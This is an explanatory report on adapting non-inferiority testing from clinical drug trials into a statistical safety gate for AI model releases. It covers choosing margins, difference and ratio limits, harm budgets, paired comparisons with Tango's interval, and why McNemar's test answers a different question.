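# Non-inferiority testing against a reference model as a safety gate for AI releases

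## What a non-inferiority test is and how it becomes a release gate

A non-inferiority test is a statistical procedure for showing that something new is not worse than an established comparator by more than a set amount, called the non-inferiority margin. Medical researchers developed it for clinical trials that compare a new drug with one doctors already use. The same procedure can serve as a safety gate for AI releases. The developer compares a candidate model, which it is considering for release, with an earlier reference model. Each model's harm rate is the share of test prompts or tasks on which a human or automated judge finds its output harmful. Before any gain in helpfulness counts, the developer must show that the candidate's harm rate is lower than the reference model's rate plus the margin.

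The formal rules for non-inferiority testing come from medicine, and their use as release gates for AI is still mostly a proposal. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) describes the decision to replace one deployed model with another as statistically informal in most organisations. Teams rely on fixed test suites, live experiments that track business metrics, or people who label samples of traffic.

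### Why drug trials use the design

The most direct way to show that a drug works is to compare it with a placebo, an inert treatment. But when a serious illness already has a good treatment, a placebo trial would withhold that treatment from some patients. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) gives this as the usual reason for running a non-inferiority trial, which compares the new drug with the existing one. The argument for the new drug is then indirect. If the old drug beats a placebo, and the new drug falls only a little short of the old one, then the new drug beats a placebo too.

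A drug that may be slightly less effective needs some other advantage. *Through the looking glass*, a 2011 review by Schumi and Wittes, lists the usual ones: fewer side effects, a better quality of life, and a dosing schedule that is easier for patients to follow. Investigators working on tuberculosis prevention, for instance, might accept slightly less protection in exchange for a simpler course of pills.

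Only part of this reasoning applies to AI. The ethical obstacle mostly disappears, because no patient goes without treatment when a developer runs an unsafe model against a test suite. The trade-off still applies, but in the opposite direction. Drug makers typically accept a little less efficacy in return for safety or convenience, while a developer using the gate accepts at most a little less safety in return for helpfulness.

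Regulators have written far more about using non-inferiority trials, which they once called clinical equivalence trials, to test efficacy than to test safety. In July 2000 the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), through which the drug regulators of the European Union, Japan and the United States agree common guidelines, completed its guideline E10 on the choice of control groups. The American edition, FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), concentrates on efficacy and adds that many of its considerations also apply to specific safety hypotheses. FDA published draft guidance on non-inferiority trials in 2010 and the final version in November 2016. The final version expressly makes no recommendations on using these trials to evaluate a drug's safety.

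The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) goes further by listing "non-inferior safety" as a trial objective in its own right. A trial with this objective aims to show that a treatment does not lead to an unacceptably large increase in the risk of an adverse reaction. The draft, which opened for consultation in November 2025, is to replace two older texts from 2000 and 2005. Its non-inferior safety objective is the closest medical precedent for a safety gate on AI models.

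### The hypotheses and the decision rule

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim that stands unless the data overturn it. In an ordinary comparison the null is that the two things are the same. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the new thing is unacceptably worse. For a harm rate p, where lower is better, the two hypotheses are:

- Null: p(candidate) − p(reference) ≥ margin
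- Alternative: p(candidate) − p(reference) < margin

The FDA writes the same pair for efficacy but reverses the subtraction to control minus test drug, because a higher efficacy number is better.

The developer estimates the difference in harm rates between the candidate and the reference model and calculates a two-sided 95% confidence interval around it. If the test were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference. The candidate passes if the upper end of the interval is below the margin, regardless of the lower end. A candidate whose true harm rate exceeds the reference model's by exactly the margin has about a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, and a worse candidate has a smaller chance.

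The margin must be set before the results are known. The EMA strongly discourages changing it later, since a sponsor can hardly prove that the data did not prompt the change. The margin's size is a judgement about how much extra harm is tolerable, which cannot be calculated.

For example, a reference model might have a measured harm rate of 2.0% and a candidate 2.3%, with a margin of 1 percentage point. If the developer uses a separate set of n prompts for each model, the usual approximate interval is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of [0.020 × 0.980 / n + 0.023 × 0.977 / n]. At these rates, a larger n narrows the interval, but the observed difference stays at 0.3 points.

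| Prompts per model | Harmful outputs, reference and candidate | 95% interval for the difference, in points | Significantly worse? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 and 23 | −1.0 to +1.6 | No | No |
| 4,000 | 80 and 92 | −0.3 to +0.94 | No | Yes |
| 20,000 | 400 and 460 | +0.02 to +0.58 | Yes | Yes |

With 1,000 prompts per model, the interval includes zero, so the developer could truthfully report "no significant difference in safety". But the same interval includes a worsening of 1.5 points, which would raise the harm rate from 2.0% to 3.5%. The test is too small to rule that out, so the candidate fails. With 4,000 prompts, the upper end falls to about 0.94 points and the candidate passes, although its measured harm rate is the same. FDA makes the same point with a hypothetical trial in which the estimated difference is zero but the new drug still fails because the interval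 is too wide.

In the bottom row, with 20,000 prompts, the candidate is demonstrably both worse than the reference and non-inferior to it. These findings are compatible because the worsening is real but smaller than the developer had agreed to tolerate. Schumi and Wittes note that the opposite of "non-inferior" is "not shown to be non-inferior", which is a different finding from "inferior". A developer who would refuse to release a model with a known worsening of 0.3 points has chosen too wide a margin.

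### Superiority and equivalence

Superiority and equivalence tests use the same interval as a non-inferiority test but set different conditions. For superiority on safety, the whole interval must lie below zero, which shows that the candidate is safer than the reference. For equivalence, the whole interval must lie between minus the margin and plus the margin. Manufacturers use equivalence trials to show that a generic drug matches the original, because a difference in either direction is a problem. Equivalence would be a bad rule for harm, because a candidate that was much safer than the reference would fail.

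Superiority testing is a more serious alternative, and some proposed gates for model updates require it. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) accepts an update only if the lower end of an interval for its gain exceeds a minimum, and it counts a tie as a failure because replacing a running model has its own costs. Across five collections of prediction tasks, 12.5% to 25.6% of the updates accepted simply for scoring higher on validation data were no better, or were worse, on fresh data. Under the stricter rule, the share was at most 1.7%. Those updates were meant to raise predictive accuracy, which is also what the rule tested. A safety gate serves a different purpose when the new model is meant to be more capable. A superiority rule would block every release that kept harm at the same level, and a reference model that already produces almost no harmful outputs leaves little room for a measurable improvement.

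All three claims need a margin or a zero line that the developer chose beforehand. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, a 2026 study of language models that write software tests, had no equivalence margin for one experiment, so it treats an interval that crosses zero as "no detectable incremental effect, not equivalence". For a later experiment, it set a range of 2 points either side of zero in advance and used the word "equivalence" only for intervals that fit wholly inside that range.

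### The release gate, step by step

Comparison with another model is already a common form of safety evaluation. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) describes teams that must decide which of several models is safer for a given language or sector, and that rerun the evaluation whenever a model changes. The non-inferiority gate turns such a comparison into a rule with a fixed order:

1. Fix the reference model, the evaluation suite and the margin.
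2. Run the reference and the finished candidate on that suite under the same conditions.
3. Require non-inferiority on safety. A candidate that fails goes no further.
4. Compare helpfulness among the candidates that passed, and only among those.

The developer should choose the suite in step 1 because the choice can reverse the verdict, and a developer who chose after seeing the results could pick whichever suite gave the verdict they wanted. In an example from *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), researchers trained Llama-8B, an open-weight language model, further on a set of mathematics problems. The resulting model's harm rate was well below the initial model's on SORRY-Bench but above it on BeaverTails-Intent, both of which are collections of unsafe requests.

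The candidate must also be finished before step 2. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) simulates a developer who tests 100 candidates, all slightly too harmful, on the same data and releases any that passes. Each test had a 5% error rate, yet the developer released a harmful model in 97.5% of the trials. Correcting for the number of candidates reduced that to 3.0%. In the paper's proposed protocol, a failed test ends the attempt and the existing model stays in service. A repaired candidate needs new test data, or a plan for repeated testing that the developer wrote down at the start.

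The order of steps 3 and 4 makes this a gate. If a developer instead combined safety and helpfulness into one score, a large enough gain in helpfulness could offset any amount of extra harm. Here it can offset only an increase smaller than the margin. Passing does not oblige anyone to release the model. Similarly, EMA warns that rejecting the null hypothesis does not automatically lead to a favourable decision on a drug, because regulators still weigh all the evidence on benefits and risks.

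### Who has to prove what

This gate puts the burden of proof on the developer who wants to release the candidate, so the candidate is held back if the evidence is weak. The more familiar regression check blocks a new model only when tests prove that it is worse than the old one. That puts the burden on whoever suspects harm, and a candidate can pass because there is too little evidence against it.

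Suppose a developer runs a small evaluation of 200 prompts per model and finds 4 harmful outputs from the reference (2%) and 10 from the candidate (5%). The interval for the difference runs from about −0.6 to +6.6 points, so the increase is not statistically significant and a regression check would pass the model. The non-inferiority gate would block it, because the interval extends above the 1-point margin. The regression check also gives developers an incentive to test less, because a smaller evaluation is less likely to find a significant worsening.

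Zhang and colleagues compare the non-inferiority rule with a "no detected harm" rule, which releases a model unless the data prove that its loss exceeds the tolerance. Higher scores are better in their setup, so their signs are the reverse of those for a harm rate. In one calculation, the updated model's true loss is 0.20, four times the tolerance of 0.05, and the measurement has a standard error of 0.10. The no-detected-harm rule releases this model with a probability of about 56%, compared with below 0.1% for the non-inferiority rule.

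They then simulated an evaluation with 32 slices (subsets such as languages or task types), 512 examples in each, and a harmful loss in one slice. The no-detected-harm rule released the model in 99.7% of trials, and the non-inferiority rule released it in 2.6%. With only one slice, the no-detected-harm rule released it in 92.7%. That rate rises with the number of slices because a developer who runs 32 tests must require stronger evidence from each to avoid false alarms, which also makes real harm harder to detect. The simulated loss was only a tenth larger than the tolerance, which is close to the hardest case for any test to catch, so the 99.7% is a poor guide to how often regression checks miss serious harm. The earlier calculation is more troubling because it used a much larger loss.

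Because the burden is on the developer, the gate can reject acceptable updates when there is too little test data, as the same paper shows. Zhang and colleagues also applied their gate to small neural networks that classify handwritten digits, with 35 to 37 test images per digit and a tolerance of 3 points. Every proposed update failed, even in a second round in which the updates were on average slightly more accurate than the existing model.

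In Balachandran's procedure, an audit can end in a certificate that the worsening is below the tolerance or in an alarm that it is above zero. The audit returns neither until the evidence supports one of them. This makes undecided cases visible, but the developer still needs a rule for handling them. Under a non-inferiority gate, the developer releases the model only if the audit returns a certificate.

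### Relative gates and absolute thresholds

The non-inferiority gate is a relative gate, which passes or fails a candidate by comparing its harm rate with the reference model's, whereas an absolute threshold compares that rate with a fixed number. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) uses an absolute threshold for applications built on language models, requiring a build to pass at least 95% of its safety tests, whatever the previous build scored.

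An absolute ceiling and a relative gate can disagree in either direction. Suppose the ceiling is a harm rate of 5% and the relative margin is 1 percentage point. If the reference model has a harm rate of 20%, a candidate at 20.3% can pass the relative gate, given enough prompts, even though its harm rate is about four times the ceiling. If the reference has a harm rate of 0.1%, a candidate at 3% has thirty times that rate but is still well under the ceiling, so only the relative gate would stop it. The result of a relative gate therefore depends heavily on the reference model. This dependence matters even more when each approved model becomes the reference for the next, because small tolerated losses can add up, a decline that drug researchers call biocreep.

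## Choosing the margin

The 1-point margin in the examples so far was arbitrary. Regulators expect a drug maker to justify its margin, and FDA recommends doing so in two steps. The first step produces M1, the whole effect that the comparator drug is expected to have over a placebo. The second produces M2, the largest loss of that effect that doctors would accept, and M2 normally becomes the margin. For a model's harm rate, the first step helps very little, so the developer has to rely on the second step's judgement about how much loss is acceptable.

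### M1 and M2 in drug trials

A non-inferiority trial usually has no placebo group, so investigators estimate M1 from earlier trials that tested the same comparator against a placebo. FDA recommends pooling those trials and using the end of the 95% confidence interval closest to no effect. Overestimating M1 could lead to the approval of an ineffective drug. If the margin is 10 points but the comparator's real effect is only 8, a trial that rules out a 10-point loss has not shown that the new drug works better than a placebo.

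FDA's example is streptokinase, a drug that dissolves the blood clots behind heart attacks. In pooled placebo trials it reduced deaths by 2.6 percentage points, and the lower end of the confidence interval, 2.1 points, became M1. The clinical judgement was that a new clot-dissolving drug should keep at least half of this benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. A trial of a newer drug, reteplase, ruled out an increase in deaths of that size, and FDA approved it.

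Sometimes the old trials give no usable M1. Six large trials tested whether aspirin prevents death after a heart attack, and in the largest, a slightly higher share of patients died on aspirin than on placebo. The pooled confidence interval included no effect, so FDA concludes that aspirin cannot be the comparator in a mortality trial. Leaving out the largest trial would inflate M1, and FDA rejects that without a sound clinical or scientific reason. For bacterial pneumonia there were no placebo trials, but old hospital studies showed death rates of 31% to 82% without antibiotics and 5% to 17% with them. This gap is so wide that FDA accepts a margin of about 10 percentage points even without placebo trials.

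M2 is a matter of clinical judgement. FDA is stricter when a treatment failure is irreversible, such as death, and more flexible when the new drug has fewer serious side effects. Trials of heart drugs now usually keep half of M1, partly because proving more would take too many patients. Drug companies had complained that the 2010 draft guidance defined M2 "vaguely" and "subjectively". FDA offered no new definition in the final version, according to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*.

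FDA is stricter about M1 than M2. If the trial cannot rule out a loss as large as M1, there is no good evidence that the new drug works, and FDA would rarely accept the result. FDA might accept a narrow miss on M2, such as proof that a drug keeps 48% of the comparator's effect when the target was 50%.

### Fixed-margin and synthesis methods

The procedure above, called the fixed-margin method, uses one 95% interval to set M1 from the old trials and another to compare the new drug with the comparator. The synthesis method combines the old and new data in a single calculation, as if a placebo group had taken part in the new trial. Under this method, the drug maker decides in advance what fraction of the comparator's effect the new drug must keep, but never states M1 or M2 as a number.

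The methods also add up uncertainty differently. If SE(old) is the standard error of the comparator's effect in past trials, and SE(new) is the standard error of the difference between the drugs in the new trial, the combined standard errors are:

- Fixed margin: SE(old) + SE(new)
- Synthesis: √[SE(old)² + SE(new)²]

The fixed-margin method always gives a wider interval than the synthesis method, which makes it harder to pass. In an example from EMA, the comparator beat placebo by 13 points with a standard error of 1.53, and the new drug beat the comparator by 5 points with a standard error of 3.06. Both methods give an estimate of 18 points for the new drug's advantage over placebo. The interval is 9.0 to 27.0 with a fixed margin and 11.3 to 24.7 with synthesis.

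EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, argued in its review of FDA's 2010 draft that M1 is "simply a nuisance parameter", meaning a quantity the calculation needs but that is of no interest in itself. FDA still prefers the fixed-margin method for ruling out a loss of M1, because its larger standard error allows for some weakening of the comparator's effect since the old trials. It permits synthesis for M2. EMA might also accept synthesis, but warns that it produces no margin in the units of the outcome, and so none that a doctor could justify clinically. That drawback rules out synthesis for a safety gate, because the developer has to state how much extra harm is tolerable.

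The old and new trials may also measure different things. An estimand is an exact definition of the effect a trial is meant to measure, including which patients count, which outcome matters, and how the analysis treats patients who stop taking the drug or switch to another. *Estimands and the Choice of Non-Inferiority Margin under ICH E9(R1)* (Mütze, Lynggaard and Rehal, 2026) applies this idea to the margin. The EMA draft calls for a smaller margin when the new trial's estimand differs from that of the old trials. AI developers face a similar problem, because a harm rate for single requests and a harm rate for long conversations are different quantities, and a margin that suits one may be far too wide for the other.

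### How an absolute margin became too lenient

The SPORTIF trials compared ximelagatran, then a new drug, with warfarin for preventing strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, a kind of irregular heartbeat. Warfarin works well, but doctors must keep testing the patient's blood to adjust the dose. Ximelagatran came in a fixed dose without this monitoring. *The beginning of the end of warfarin?* explains that SPORTIF III and SPORTIF V used the same non-inferiority criterion. *Ximelagatran vs warfarin for stroke prevention in patients with nonvalvular atrial fibrillation* gives the margin for SPORTIF V, which had 3,922 patients, as 2.0 percentage points per year.

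That margin looks reasonable given the six older trials of warfarin against placebo that FDA lists. Their combined figures give about 2.4 strokes and similar events per 100 patients per year on warfarin and 6.5 on placebo. The difference is about 4 points, so a drug that was worse than warfarin by the full 2-point margin would still keep roughly half of warfarin's benefit.

But events were much rarer in SPORTIF V, where 88 patients had one in 6,405 patient-years of follow-up. The FDA puts the relative risk at 1.39, so if the follow-up was split evenly between the drugs, the rates were about 1.2% per year on warfarin and 1.6% on ximelagatran. The upper end of the confidence interval for the difference is about 1 percentage point, well inside the 2-point margin.

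The margin was about twice warfarin's whole effect, so a drug that did nothing would probably have passed. On FDA's conservative estimate, going without warfarin raises the risk about 1.9 times. With a rate of 1.2% on warfarin, patients on no treatment would have a rate of about 2.2%, a difference of only about 1 point.

FDA's own analysis uses ratios. The pooled relative risk for warfarin against placebo was 0.361, with an upper limit of 0.527, so M1 is 1 divided by 0.527, or 1.898. Halving that effect on a logarithmic scale gives an M2 of 1.378. The interval for ximelagatran against warfarin ran from 0.91 to 2.12, so the trial failed to rule out a loss of M2 or even of M1. The synthesis method gave the same result. Its test statistic was −0.79, compared with −0.62 for the fixed-margin method, and had to fall below −1.96.

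The FDA had faced this problem with streptokinase. Heart attack patients were surviving more often even without the drug, so the 2.1-point benefit in M1 was shrinking, and later trials of clot-dissolving drugs used relative risk instead. A trial of tenecteplase had to rule out a relative risk of 1.14 against the existing drug, and its upper confidence limit was 1.104. A later trial of apixaban against warfarin also used a ratio, with a margin of 1.38, according to the trial report quoted in Statsols' *Sample Size Determination Example*.

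The same thing can happen to a developer with a fixed 1-point margin. If the reference model's harm rate is 2%, the margin allows a rate of up to 3%, or 1.5 times the reference rate. If a later reference model has a harm rate of 0.2%, the same margin allows up to 1.2%, or six times the reference rate.

### A helpful-only model in the place of placebo

To copy the drug method, a developer would need a counterpart to the placebo. The obvious choice is a helpful-only model, which is trained to be helpful but has no safety training. The difference between its harm rate and the reference model's would be the effect of safety training and would serve as M1.

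Suppose the helpful-only model produces harmful outputs on 40% of prompts and the reference model on 2%. M1 is then 38 percentage points. If the candidate must keep half of this effect, its harm rate can be up to 19 points above the reference model's, or 21%. On the log-ratio scale that the FDA used for warfarin, the effect is a ratio of 20, because the helpful-only model's rate is 20 times the reference model's. Keeping half of the effect on this scale limits the candidate to the square root of 20, or about 4.5, times the reference model's rate, which is a harm rate of about 8.9%.

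| Share of the safety effect to keep | Harm rate permitted, using differences | Harm rate permitted, using log ratios |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21.0% | 8.9% |
| 75% | 11.5% | 4.2% |
| 90% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| 95% | 3.9% | 2.3% |

Estimating M1 conservatively barely changes this. With 1,000 prompts for each model, the lower end of the interval for the gap is about 34.8 points, and keeping half of that still permits a harm rate of 19.4%.

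The derivation fails because it solves a problem that the developer doesn't have. Drug trials use M1 to show that a new drug is better than nothing when there is no placebo group, but a developer can run the helpful-only model on the same prompts as the candidate and compare them directly. Doing better than the helpful-only model is also very easy, since even a candidate with a harm rate of 35% would do it. And if the developer holds the candidate back, users keep the reference model, with its harm rate of 2%, rather than getting the helpful-only model.

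Keeping half the effect also makes the gate looser as the underlying model becomes more dangerous. Suppose a more capable helpful-only model produces harmful outputs on 80% of prompts, while the reference model stays at 2%. The margin now permits a harmful-output rate of 41% on the difference scale and 12.6% on the log-ratio scale.

The margin therefore has to be based on how much extra harm is tolerable. EMA takes the same position on drugs. In its draft, it accepts preserving a fraction of the comparator's effect as evidence that a drug beats placebo, but not as a clinical reason for tolerating the loss of the rest. If a comparator has a large effect, "it does not follow that a large reduction in efficacy would be clinically acceptable." For safety comparisons, such as trials that look for heart attacks and strokes, EMA bases the margin on an acceptable increase in risk.

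### Objections to a margin based on tolerable harm

The drug method could preserve a larger fraction of the effect than half. Keeping 95% on the log-ratio scale would permit a harm rate of only 2.3%, which many developers might find acceptable. But the only apparent reason to choose 95% is that 2.3% looks tolerable. It is simpler to state the tolerable increase directly, and that number doesn't change when the helpful-only model does.

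Deciding how much extra harm is tolerable is subjective, but so is choosing M2 in the drug method, even though that method also uses data from past trials. The custom of keeping half of the established drug's effect partly reflects the cost of larger trials. Stating the margin as extra harm at least lets outsiders see how much the developer has decided to accept.

The harm rate on test prompts is not the rate of harm in the world, and this objection is harder to answer. Test suites often consist largely of unsafe requests, while most real requests are harmless. Some harmful outputs do no damage, and a few could do a great deal. To judge whether an extra 0.5 percentage points is tolerable, the developer has to estimate how often unsafe requests occur in real use and how much damage a harmful answer does. A margin set to preserve a fraction of the safety effect doesn't need these estimates,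 but only because it ignores the consequences. The estimates may be poor, and uncertainty about them is a reason to choose a smaller margin.

For a release gate, EMA's draft is a better guide than FDA's approach to whether a candidate that promises to be much more helpful should get a wider margin. FDA allows something like this for a drug with an important advantage elsewhere. EMA's draft does not let sponsors widen the margin for advantages they merely expect, although regulators can weigh those advantages once a trial has demonstrated them. Developers usually expect a new model to be more helpful, so they would nearly always have grounds for a wider margin if expected advantages counted.

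A developer should still use the helpful-only model to check the margin, even though the margin itself is set another way. FDA's rule that M2 can never exceed M1 implies that the margin should be no larger than the gap in harm rate between the helpful-only and reference models. Suppose those rates are 2.5% and 2.0% on some test suite. With a 1-point margin, a model with no safety training could pass, given enough prompts.

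### Where AI researchers take their margins from

Some recent AI papers fix a margin in advance but base it on what their tests can measure. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a margin of 2 points to compare the accuracy of decision models. With 2,000 test items and an accuracy near 95%, the confidence interval extends about 1 point on either side, and the paper gives 2 points as the smallest margin its paired comparisons can resolve. It describes this margin as "set by the resolution of the measurement, not by a cost" and recommends a smaller one where a wrong action costs much more than a review.

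*DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026), which tests whether a detection model performs equally well across different groups, compares its margin with those of three clinical trials. One of them, CAP-IT, compared doses and durations of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia and used a margin of 8 points. The measured difference was 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to +3.9. The trial supports using the statistical procedure, but its margin is specific to that disease and outcome. If the reference model had a harm rate of 2%, an 8-point margin would allow a new model a rate of up to 10%, five times as high.

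*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends tying the margin to something substantive rather than picking a round number. Its examples are a service agreement, an energy budget and a known noise floor, the variation that appears even when nothing has changed. A noise floor is a sensible basis for showing that a cheaper method is about as accurate, but a poor one when testing for harm, because a noisier test would justify a wider margin. EMA warns against this in drug trials, saying that if a feasible trial cannot rule out an important loss, the sponsor should admit that rather than invent a margin the trial can meet.

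### Differences and ratios

The simplest margin is a difference, such as 1 percentage point. It is easy to explain and converts directly into a number of extra harmful outputs. A ratio margin limits the candidate's harm rate to a multiple of the reference model's, such as 1.5 times. The two agree when the reference model's harm rate is 2% and diverge elsewhere:

| Reference model's harm rate | Limit with a 1-point difference | Limit with a ratio of 1.5 |
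|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 30% |
| 2% | 3% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.15% |

A developer can require the candidate model to meet both a limit on the difference in harm rates and a limit on their ratio, so that the stricter one always applies. A limit on the difference alone is too lenient when harm is rare, as in SPORTIF V, and a limit on the ratio alone is too lenient when harm is common, because increasing a high rate by half adds a lot of harm.

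Testing a ratio takes many prompts when harm rates are low, because the precision depends on the number of harmful outputs rather than the number of prompts. If the candidate and reference are equally safe and the developer wants an 80% chance of passing with a ratio limit of 1.5, the test needs about 4,700 prompts per model at a harm rate of 2% and about 95,000 at 0.1%. If the reference model produces no harmful outputs, the ratio is undefined and the developer needs to use a difference instead.

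### Severity, zero margins and harm budgets

The developer can divide harms into categories and use smaller margins for the more severe ones, since one margin for all harms would treat an insult and instructions for making a weapon as equally bad. The FDA is similarly stricter about irreversible outcomes. If the developer judges one kind of harmful output to be ten times as damaging as another, it could allow a tenth of the increase, for instance 0.1 points instead of 1.

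At the same harm rate, a margin one tenth the size needs about 100 times as many prompts. For the most severe harms, a large enough test may be impractical, and the developer then has to rely on other evidence or hold the model back.

A zero margin would tolerate no worsening in such harms, but it also turns the gate into a superiority test, so the developer has to prove an improvement. A candidate that is exactly as safe as the reference has about a 2.5% chance of passing, and adding more prompts doesn't help. Even if the harm rate falls from 2.0% to 1.7%, the developer needs about 32,000 prompts per model for an 80% chance of showing it. A developer who wants to permit equally safe models therefore has to set a margin above zero, however small. Testing against a phrase such as "negligible margin of error", from the EU's code of practice, also requires a specific number.

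A harm budget is the number of extra harmful outputs the developer is prepared to accept over a stated volume of use. The margin is that number divided by the volume. Suppose users send 1 million requests a month of the kind in the test suite. A margin of 1 percentage point would allow 10,000 extra harmful outputs a month. If the budget is 500, the margin has to be 0.05 percentage points.

Unlike a percentage, a budget reflects the scale of deployment. If use triples after release, the same 0.05-point margin allows 1,500 extra harmful outputs, so the developer should set the budget for the highest volume it expects. Each later release would also have its own budget, and the increases can add up. The main difficulty is again the size of the test. At a reference harm rate of 2%, an equally safe candidate would need about 1.2 million prompts per model for an 80% chance of meeting the 0.05-point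 margin, compared with about 63,000 at a rate of 0.1%.

### FDA's limits on cardiovascular risk

Medicine has already used margins based on tolerable risk. In December 2008, the FDA issued guidance on new drugs for type 2 diabetes, after concern that some of these drugs might cause heart attacks. The agency asked drug makers to compare rates of heart attacks, strokes and similar events between patients on the new drug and a control group. Before approval, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8. If it fell between 1.3 and 1.8, the maker generally had to run a further trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3.

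These limits set how large an increase in risk FDA wanted ruled out, first with the data available at approval and then with more. They were not meant to preserve an effect, because no diabetes drug had protected the control group from heart attacks. In March 2020, FDA withdrew the guidance and proposed a replacement without fixed ratio limits. In the new draft, FDA asks for safety data covering at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the drug, with enough patients who are older or who have heart or kidney disease.

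A developer could adapt the two stages by allowing a small, closely monitored release after the candidate meets the looser limit, and a general release only after a larger evaluation shows that it meets the stricter one. With a reference harm rate of 2%, the looser ratio limit of 1.8 corresponds to a harm rate of 3.6%, and the stricter limit of 1.3 to 2.6%. This approach makes sense only for harms that are tolerable at the looser limit while the evaluation continues. For severe and irreversible harms, the candidate should meet the stricter limit before any release.

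### Who sets the margin, and when

A drug maker proposes the margin and has to defend it to a regulator. EMA tells sponsors to follow any recommendations it has made for the disease, and recommends consulting experts or patient representatives, especially when clinical evidence is sparse. An AI developer has a stronger interest in releasing its model than in choosing a strict margin, so the release team should not set the margin alone. People who understand the particular harm and people who might suffer from it should help to set the margin. An outside evaluator or regulator could then approve it before the test begins.

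The timing matters because any result will pass if the margin is wide enough. With 4,000 prompts per model in the earlier example, the upper end of the interval was 0.94 points. A developer who saw that figure first could choose a margin of 1 point and announce a pass, or choose 1.5 points if the figure had been 1.4. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) studies margins that researchers choose after seeing the data. But even if a method controlled the error rate for such margins, the person deciding how much harm is tolerable would already know which answer would allow the release.

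FDA has sometimes relaxed a target after seeing trial results. Two trials tested Xeloda, a pill for colorectal cancer, against an older treatment, and the target was to keep at least half of the older treatment's effect on survival. One trial showed that Xeloda lost at most 39% of that effect, but the other showed only that it lost at most 90%. FDA relaxed the target because there were two trials, and because better tumour responses and the close chemical similarity between the drugs supported the results. Even the weaker trial indicated that Xeloda kept some benefit. A developer who relaxes a harm margin has no comparable reassurance, because a candidate that misses the margin may be more harmful than the developer had agreed to accept.

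Besides the size of the margin, the developer should fix in advance the scale, the categories of harm and the assumed volume of use, and should write down what happens if the reference model's harm rate is lower than expected. SPORTIF V used a margin set in advance, but it became too lenient because strokes were rarer than in the older trials. A rule that requires both a difference of less than 1 percentage point and a ratio below 1.5 automatically tightens the limit when the reference model's rate is low. If that rate turns out to be 0.2% instead of 2%, the candidate's limit falls from 3% to 0.3%.

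## Running the test for one harm, for several, and then for helpfulness

The earlier example with 4,000 prompts gave each model its own set. Giving both models the same prompts is better, because each prompt then produces a pair of verdicts. Prompts where both answers are harmful, or neither is, add nothing to the difference between the harm rates, so the difference comes entirely from the discordant pairs, where only one model's answer is harmful.

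### One harm, with paired answers

Suppose both models answer the same 4,000 prompts and produce the same totals as before, with 80 harmful outputs from the reference model and 92 from the candidate:

| | Reference harmful | Reference not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate harmful | 50 | 42 |
| Candidate not harmful | 30 | 3,878 |

Let b be the number of prompts where only the candidate is harmful (42), c the number where only the reference is harmful (30), and n the number of prompts. Then:

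- Estimated difference in harm rates: (b − c) / n
- Standard error: √[b + c − (b − c)² / n] / n

The difference is 0.3 points, as it was with separate prompts, but the 95% interval now runs from −0.12 to +0.72 points, with its upper end down from 0.94.

Pairing reduces the standard error more when the two models tend to fail on the same prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends pairing wherever practicable, because scores tend to be correlated even between unrelated models. The correlation is often stronger between versions of one model. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with compressed versions that are cheaper to run. These versions typically answer about half the test questions correctly and disagree with the original on about 10%. At those rates, ignoring the pairing would make the standard error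 about 2.2 times too large.

### An interval for rare harms

The formula above fails when harmful outputs are rare. If a test produces no discordant pairs, the standard error is zero, so the candidate would pass any margin after ten prompts. Toshiro Tango published a better interval in 1998. It considers each possible true difference δ in turn and calculates how surprising the data would be if δ were correct:

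z(δ) = (b − c − nδ) / √{n[2q + δ(1 − δ)]}

Here q is the most likely rate of reference-only harm if the true difference were δ. It equals [√(B² + 8ncδ(1 − δ)) − B] / 4n, where B = (2n − b + c)δ − b − c. The 95% interval contains every δ for which z(δ) lies between −1.96 and +1.96.

Tango's method calculates the standard error from the difference under test instead of from the observed counts alone. If the true worsening were 1 point, the candidate alone would be harmful on at least 1% of prompts, and the method allows for this even when the sample contains no such prompt. With no discordant pairs, the upper end of the interval is 3.84 / (n + 3.84), which is 28% after 10 prompts and 3.7% after 100. A candidate therefore needs at least 381 prompts to pass a 1-point margin, even if it never disagrees with the reference. In the 4,000-prompt example, Tango's upper end is 0.73 points instead of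 0.72, so the choice of interval matters little once there are dozens of discordant pairs.

*SafeStart* (2026) studies how much less safe a language model becomes when it runs with fewer of its internal components active. Under its non-inferiority rule, the modified model passes if the upper end of Tango's 90% interval for the paired change is below 3 points. A model exactly at the margin has a 5% chance of passing, twice its chance under the 95% interval used here.

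### Why McNemar's test answers a different question

The usual test for paired yes-or-no results is McNemar's test (1947). Its null hypothesis is that the two models have equal rates, and its statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c). In the example this is 144 / 72, or 2.0, which gives a p-value of about 0.16. This result is not significant, but that is not evidence that the difference is smaller than the margin.

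McNemar's statistic also leaves out the number of prompts. Suppose the same 42 and 30 discordant pairs came from tests of different sizes:

| Prompts | McNemar p-value | Difference, in points | Upper end of 95% interval | Passes a 1-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 1.2 | 2.9 | No |
| 4,000 | 0.16 | 0.3 | 0.73 | Yes |
| 40,000 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.07 | Yes |

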